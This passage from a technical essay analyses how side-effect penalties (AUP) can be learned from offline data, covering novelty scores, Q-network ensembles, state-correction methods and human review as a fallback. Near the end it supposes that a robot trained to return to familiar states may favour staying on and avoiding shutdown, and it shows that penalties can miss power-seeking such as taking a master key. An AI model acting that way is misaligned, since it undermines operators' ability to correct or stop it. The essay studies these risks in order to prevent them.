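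Every step in the dataset must also lead either to a state in which the data contain another action or to a true end of the episode. A log that stops partway through an episode can break this condition at its last state. If the condition holds and the environment is deterministic, batch-constrained Q-learning finds the best policy that the recorded steps allow. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data.

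Thirty auxiliary goals could therefore share one dataset. Sharing the data would also help with the goods lift that the auxiliary policy never learned to use, because batch-constrained Q-learning can combine a lift ride from one episode with crate-stacking from another if the recorded states connect.

The AUP penalty needs data that covers more than one policy well, though. For each auxiliary goal, the data must contain the action $a$ in state $s$, the no-op in the same state, and every step that the goal's policy would take after each. Batch-constrained learning keeps the later steps within the data, but the designers have to supply data for both first steps.

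In SafeLife they could hardly do so, because almost no exact state occurs twice. Most recorded states therefore have only one recorded action. If that action is a move, the data can determine the value of moving, but not the value of doing nothing. A neural network can estimate the missing value from similar states, but then the guarantee no longer applies.

The threshold τ could cause a different problem if the designers used it to restrict the penalized policy. Suppose the auxiliary agent takes one action 60% of the time and does nothing 10% of the time. The threshold would then prevent the robot from doing nothing, because the no-op would need a probability of at least 18%. Making the auxiliary agent do nothing on one step in nine, which helped with CQL, might still leave the no-op below 18%. The designers should exempt the no-op from the restriction.

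### What recorded steps leave out

Even when every recorded value is exact, a Q-function restricted to recorded steps gives only the best return available through those steps, which may be lower than the attainable utility. The resulting penalty can be too low or too high, as these examples show. In each, the data contain both the action and the no-op.

| Action | True values (action, no-op) | Values through recorded steps | Correct penalty | Learned penalty |
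|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a master key before a guard locks it away | 18, 10 | 10, 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Brick up a door the robot has never opened | 4, 10 | 4, 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Climb to a loft from which the log never shows a return | 10, 10 | 3, 10 | 0 | 7 |

The master key is the most worrying case. The robot has picked up the key before but never used it, so the data don't show what it opens, and a large gain in power brings no penalty. More exploration would reveal the key's value, but only by having the robot use it.

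If the designers also restrict the penalized policy to recorded steps, every value in its penalties comes from the data, but the robot can't build the second assembly line because its crate-stacking log contains no half-built frame. Adding a log of construction work wouldn't be enough, because neither log would include a crate being stacked beside a half-built frame, which is a different state from the same crate being stacked in an empty hall.

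The designers would need episodes that combine the two. In a simulator, they could interrupt construction at random points and let each auxiliary policy take over, starting some runs with the no-op and others with the robot's intended action. This seems the most direct way to make the auxiliary data cover the states the penalized policy visits. In a real factory, they could do the same for harmless actions, but hardly for destructive ones such as cutting up the crane.

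### Subtracting a novelty score

A designer can make unfamiliar actions less attractive instead of ruling them out. Agents meant to explore often receive a bonus for novelty, such as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an action they have tried $n$ times. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration*, Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues (2021) subtract this kind of bonus instead of adding it.

Where they subtract it matters. An offline agent trains only on recorded steps, which are all fairly familiar, so subtracting their novelty from their rewards changes almost nothing. The target for entering the switch room would still be 9. Rezaeifar and colleagues therefore subtract the score $b$ from the value of the *next* action:

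$$\text{target} = r + \gamma \max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a') - b(s',a')\big]$$

If the untried lever has a value of 10 and a novelty score of 8, it now counts as 2. The best familiar action, at 4, therefore determines the target, which is again 3.6. The novelty score is based on how badly a variational autoencoder, trained on recorded states and actions, reconstructs a new state-action pair. The resulting agent was competitive with the best existing methods on simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

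If AUP's designers subtracted novelty from the auxiliary values, they would distort the penalty much as CQL does. A more promising option is to leave those values alone and subtract novelty from the penalized reward:

$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\text{PENALTY}(s,a) - \beta\,b(s,a)$$

Here β sets the weight on novelty. Subtracting the novelty penalty from the immediate reward works because the penalized policy trains by acting, so its own experience includes unfamiliar steps. But $b$ must measure novelty relative to the data that trained the auxiliary Q-functions. If the novelty detector kept learning during penalized training while the Q-network stayed frozen, the novelty score would fall with every visit even though the Q-network's errors stayed the same.

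Random network distillation is a popular way to compute the score. A fixed network with random weights converts each input into a list of numbers, $\bar f$, and a second network, $f$, learns to predict those numbers for the training data. Its predictions should be poor on anything unfamiliar. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, use

$$b(s,a) = \big\|f(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\|^2$$

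Many versions use only the state as input. Such a detector would miss the robot cutting the crane's beam, because the robot is standing in a familiar place. Nikulin and colleagues also include the action, so their score could be high before the cut. This is valuable for AUP because the stepwise baseline penalizes the damage only at the step when the robot makes the cut.

The detector also has to distinguish recorded actions from others. Rezaeifar and colleagues found that random network distillation couldn't do this, whereas Nikulin and colleagues found that it could. The later team suggests the difference may be because the earlier code used a predictor two layers smaller than the random network. But a predictor that was too large sometimes made accurate predictions for unfamiliar inputs, so the detector could miss them. Across six hopping and walking datasets, changing how the predictor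 combined the state and action raised the average score from 67.3 to 99.9. With a good design, a single detector did about as well as a method that can need 50 Q-networks.

### Why novelty is not impact

A novelty score measures how little data the agent has about an action, not what the action does. Suppose the gridworld agent pushed the crate into the corner 400 times during random exploration and opened a harmless door once. If the score is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n is the number of times the agent has taken the action, pushing the crate scores 0.05 and opening the door scores 1. The harmless action therefore scores twenty times as high as the irreversible one.

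As an agent gains more experience of damage, the novelty score for causing it falls, while the AUP penalty becomes more accurate. Novelty is therefore a poor substitute for the penalty, but it is useful for detecting when the penalty may be inaccurate.

Adding the two is a crude way to use that sign. When the robot needed steel, the learned total was 0.95 for cutting up the crane and 0.8 for using the store. A novelty deduction of just over 0.15 for cutting up the crane would make the robot choose the store. But if the same deduction applied to every step of a harmless 20-step trip through an unfamiliar yard, the deductions would total about 2.3 after discounting at γ = 0.97, more than twice the task reward.

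Recent offline methods are more selective about which unfamiliar actions they penalize. The method in *Beyond Penalization* (2026) doesn't change the values of familiar actions, but it lowers the values of unfamiliar actions it classifies as detrimental and raises those of unfamiliar actions it classifies as beneficial. It classifies them by their value to the agent. For a robot that needs steel, cutting up the crane might well count as beneficial, so AUP would need a separate judgement about side effects.

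### Disagreement among Q-networks

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Networks with plenty of relevant data should give similar values, so many offline methods treat disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this with just two Q-networks:

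$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2}(Q_1+Q_2), \qquad \delta_Q = \tfrac{1}{2}|Q_1-Q_2|, \qquad Q_{\text{LB}} = \mu - \beta\,\delta_Q$$

The last quantity is a cautious estimate called a lower confidence bound, and β sets how cautious it is. At β = 1, the value used throughout, the bound equals the smaller of the two outputs. For outputs of 4 and 10, the mean is 7 and the spread is 3, so the bound is 7 − 3 = 4.

The "auxiliary policy" in their title temporarily replaces the agent's policy during training and shifts each proposed action slightly in the direction that raises the lower bound. It is unrelated to auxiliary reward functions.

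Zhang and colleagues compared value estimates with the returns from 1,000 episodes, a measure closer to what AUP needs than a task score. Adding their method to an existing agent reduced the error from 132.85 to 17.45 on one dataset for a simulated running robot. In a large maze, the error fell only from 110.89 to 64.32, close to CQL's 65.79. Both comparisons concern the values of the actions each policy takes, so they don't show whether the difference between an action and the no-op became more accurate.

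An AUP designer could use $\mu - \beta\delta_Q$ and $\mu + \beta\delta_Q$ as the lower and upper bounds in the cautious penalty. But it's better to subtract within each network first. Suppose one network values damaging the crane at 2 and doing nothing at 10, while another gives 7 and 15. Separate intervals allow a penalty as high as 13, because they combine the low value from one network with the high value from the other. Within each network, the difference is 8. With $K$ networks for one auxiliary goal, a cautious penalty could be

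$$\max_{k=1,\dots,K} \big|Q_k(s,a) - Q_k(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

This lets shared errors cancel within each network and covers both losses and gains in ability. It also increases the penalty caused by noise. If ten networks have independent differential errors with standard deviation σ, the expected penalty for a harmless action is about 1.9σ, compared with 0.8σ for one network. At ten networks per goal, thirty auxiliary goals would need 300 networks, and Nikulin and colleagues report that one ensemble method can require up to 500 for a single goal. They also couldn't get a non-zero score from two leading ensemble methods on a set of maze tasks, though both did well on walking and running tasks.

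The more basic weakness is that the networks can all give the same wrong estimate. If both recorded rides in the goods lift went well, every network will learn that the lift never jams. Giving each network a different sample of the data wouldn't help, because no sample would contain a jam.

Agreement within an ensemble could even increase as states become less familiar. If outputs drift towards the average of the training targets, as Kang and colleagues observed, networks trained on the same data will drift towards the same values. The ensemble will then report low uncertainty for states unlike any in its training data. Whether auxiliary Q-networks behave this way is untested.

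Q-networks can agree on a wrong answer, so a designer can reduce the risk of missing such errors by combining disagreement with a novelty score. The score depends on the input and can be high even when every Q-network gives the same answer. It would flag an unfamiliar building, but might not flag a lift that the robot has used twice.

### Training the policy to return to familiar states

Restricting an agent to familiar actions doesn't always keep it in familiar states. In *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Jiang, Yao and Tan show a simulated walking robot, trained with CQL, that falls after something knocks it because it never learned from its data how to recover. They train the policy to choose actions that lead back to the kinds of states in the dataset.

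Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, develop this idea into a method called SCAS. ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data.) They first learn a model $M$ that predicts the next state. They then take a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, add a little random noise to $s$ to get $\hat s$, and train the policy π to reach $s'$ from there. The policy learns to keep the following quantity small while also seeking high Q-values:

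$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}\;\big\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)) - s'\big\|^2\Big]$$

The squared term is the distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one. The exponential gives more weight to steps that lead to better states. At α = 5, the default, a step that raises the value by 0.2 gets a weight of 2.7, and one that lowers it by 0.2 gets 0.37.

The most relevant test of SCAS started agents outside the training data. The task was to steer a point to a goal on a rectangular map. The training data excluded every recorded step that touched one corner region, a quarter of the map's area, and the agents started at random positions inside that region. SCAS left the region after 22.8 steps on average, compared with 37.7 for the next-best method and 63.8 for CQL. SCAS also had the highest task score, 571.9, and the second-highest was 335.0.

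The agent clearly succeeds at returning to familiar states, which is impressive given how little noise was used in training. But it is a point on an empty map, so it can't break anything, and it only has to move in roughly the right direction to escape. Mao and colleagues also focus on continuous control and leave discrete settings to future work. SafeLife would need another way to generate the disturbed states, because each cell holds one of a fixed set of objects and a small amount of noise has no obvious meaning there.

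The method in *RAD* (2025) retrieves good states from the dataset and steers the agent towards them. Its agents trained on one dataset, then started from states in another that a random policy had collected. On simulated hopping and walking, they earned substantially higher returns than the other methods tested.

For AUP, returning to familiar states would put the robot back where its auxiliary Q-functions are reliable. If somebody pushed it through the side door into the yard, going back inside would often be sensible. But going back could not make up for a penalty that was too low at an earlier step.

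### When going back causes harm

The finished assembly line is an unfamiliar state for a robot whose data come from stacking crates, so the quickest way back to familiar states might be to take the line apart. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to undo work in this way, but training the policy to return to familiar states would bring that incentive back.

SCAS's preference for valuable states might not protect the line, because it applies only to next states in the dataset, and no recorded step leads to a finished line. The task reward could still outweigh the pull towards familiar states, but then the robot would also have less incentive to return to them when it should.

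Similarly, if a worker moves the tools or puts up a new shelf, the hall becomes less familiar, and the robot may put everything back. The problem could be more serious with shutdown. A robot's logs normally cover only the time when it is running, so a policy that favours familiar states may favour staying on. An accurate AUP penalty would discourage the robot from avoiding shutdown, but the penalty is least reliable in unfamiliar states, which is where the correction operates.

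The designers could limit the correction to things that the robot should control, such as its own balance and position. The robot could then step back from the yard without touching the shelf. But the designers would have to decide in advance which changes to include, and AUP is appealing because they don't have to list side effects one by one. They could also apply the AUP penalty to each corrective action, but its values may be wrong for those actions.

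A simpler response is for the robot to take the no-op whenever the novelty score or the disagreement is too high for either the intended action or the no-op itself. The no-op wouldn't dismantle the assembly line or move the worker's shelf. This response also avoids the main drawback of a novelty deduction, because the robot loses no reward on familiar steps.

Doing nothing can leave the robot stuck, so it could also ask a person to review the action. The reviewer should see the action's likely physical consequences, since an auxiliary value based on an encoder's output would mean little to anyone. A reviewer who knows what the master key opens could supply information missing from every Q-function. If the reviewer approves a harmless action, its result can be added to the auxiliary data so that the robot needs less help next time. No AUP experiment seems to have tested either fallback.

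Review is practical only if alarms are fairly rare. A detector that wrongly raised an alarm on 1% of steps would interrupt a typical 780-step AUP episode on append-still about eight times. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce interruptions but miss more of the dangerous actions. People may also start approving requests without much thought when most of them are harmless.

The no-op also has limits, because the state can become less familiar while the agent does nothing. A robot that stops halfway up a ramp may roll backwards while it waits for an answer, and in SafeLife, spawners keep creating cells around a motionless agent. An agent that waits for familiar conditions may therefore never start again.

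With a model of its surroundings, the robot could check for unfamiliar states earlier. Before climbing the ramp, it could simulate the climb followed by several no-ops, and go ahead only if the resulting states were still familiar. This would let it stop while stopping is still safe. It wouldn't help where the surroundings change by themselves, because the robot can end up in states outside its data without taking any action.
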